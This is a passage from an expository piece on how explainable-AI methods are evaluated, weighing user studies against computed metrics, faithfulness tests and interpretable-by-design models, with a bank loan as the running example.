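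These are good reasons not to rely on people's opinions, but weaker reasons not to measure their decisions. If a loan officer approves the wrong applicants, the officer's accuracy drops even if they liked the explanation. Computed metrics can also give explanations high scores for looking right. One example is coherence, which was among the properties researchers computed most often.

Pičulin and colleagues consider user studies essential because XAI is meant to meet the needs of society. Suh and colleagues compare an explanation to a signal, which explains nothing until someone receives and understands it. They also point out that a drug company would never sell a new drug without clinical trials, however well it had done in simulations and in mice. They respond to the objection that human participants are biased and hard to sample by arguing that the same is true of the datasets researchers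 use to measure accuracy. They allow exceptions, such as a model that helps scientists discover a principle, because experts can check the principle directly.

The comparison with drugs also shows why user studies may not be the best place to start. Drug companies run laboratory tests before trials, partly to avoid giving people something harmful. An explanation that misstates why the bank refused a loan could do well in a user study, because participants couldn't see the error. If applicants will use explanations to contest decisions, the bank should first test whether the explanations are faithful, then whether applicants can understand and use those that pass. For a loan officer who only needs to know when to overrule the model, a study of the officer's decisions could reasonably come first.

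In their 2026 position paper for ICML, Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that researchers have been inventing methods before deciding what the methods should achieve. Only 11 per cent of the papers they surveyed formally defined explainability. They propose that reviewers ask five things of a paper: whether it defines its goal precisely, whether an experiment could refute its claims, whether it tests faithfulness, whether it has a concrete application ("helps trust" would not count), and whether people have tried the method in its intended setting. Srinivas admits that the team's own papers don't necessarily meet all five criteria.

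Moshkovitz and colleagues respond to the objection that useful methods often come before theory, as they did in deep learning. They argue that deep learning had a clear measure of progress, since everyone could see whether a new network classified more images correctly. Nobody can show in the same way that explanations have improved. They also say they do not want a pause in developing new methods.

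They praise research on counterfactuals for its precise goal, which is to find the smallest feasible change that alters a prediction. But this research suggests that good definitions are not enough. Keane and colleagues reported that only 21 per cent of the counterfactual methods they reviewed had been tested on users, and later experiments found that people often preferred counterfactuals other than the closest or sparsest. The definition made it easy to measure success at something users didn't necessarily want. A paper that met all five criteria would avoid this problem, but it would require the user study that most researchers now skip.

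Cynthia Rudin, a co-author of the position paper, has long argued that important decisions should instead rely on models that people can read directly. The bank's loan formula needs no faithfulness test because the formula is the model. By the language model's count, about half of the 617 recent papers claimed to be mainly about models that are interpretable by design, twice the share that focused on post-hoc explanations.

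Rudin's solution is strongest for tabular data, where a readable model may predict as well as a complex one. It is not yet available for large language models, and it does not guarantee that people understand the model. Nauta and colleagues cite Lipton's warning that a readable model can grow too large to follow, and Suh and colleagues found papers that skipped human testing on the grounds that their model was explainable by design. Even experts who help build a system can greatly overestimate how well they understand it, according to earlier work by one of Suh's co-authors.

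Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed nine volunteers who used only interpretable models. Seven said the models had helped significantly, and the other two said moderately. This was a better result than in the main group, but nine people are too few to show much. None of the nine had used a quantitative metric to check the explanations, and three did not know how to check their quality.
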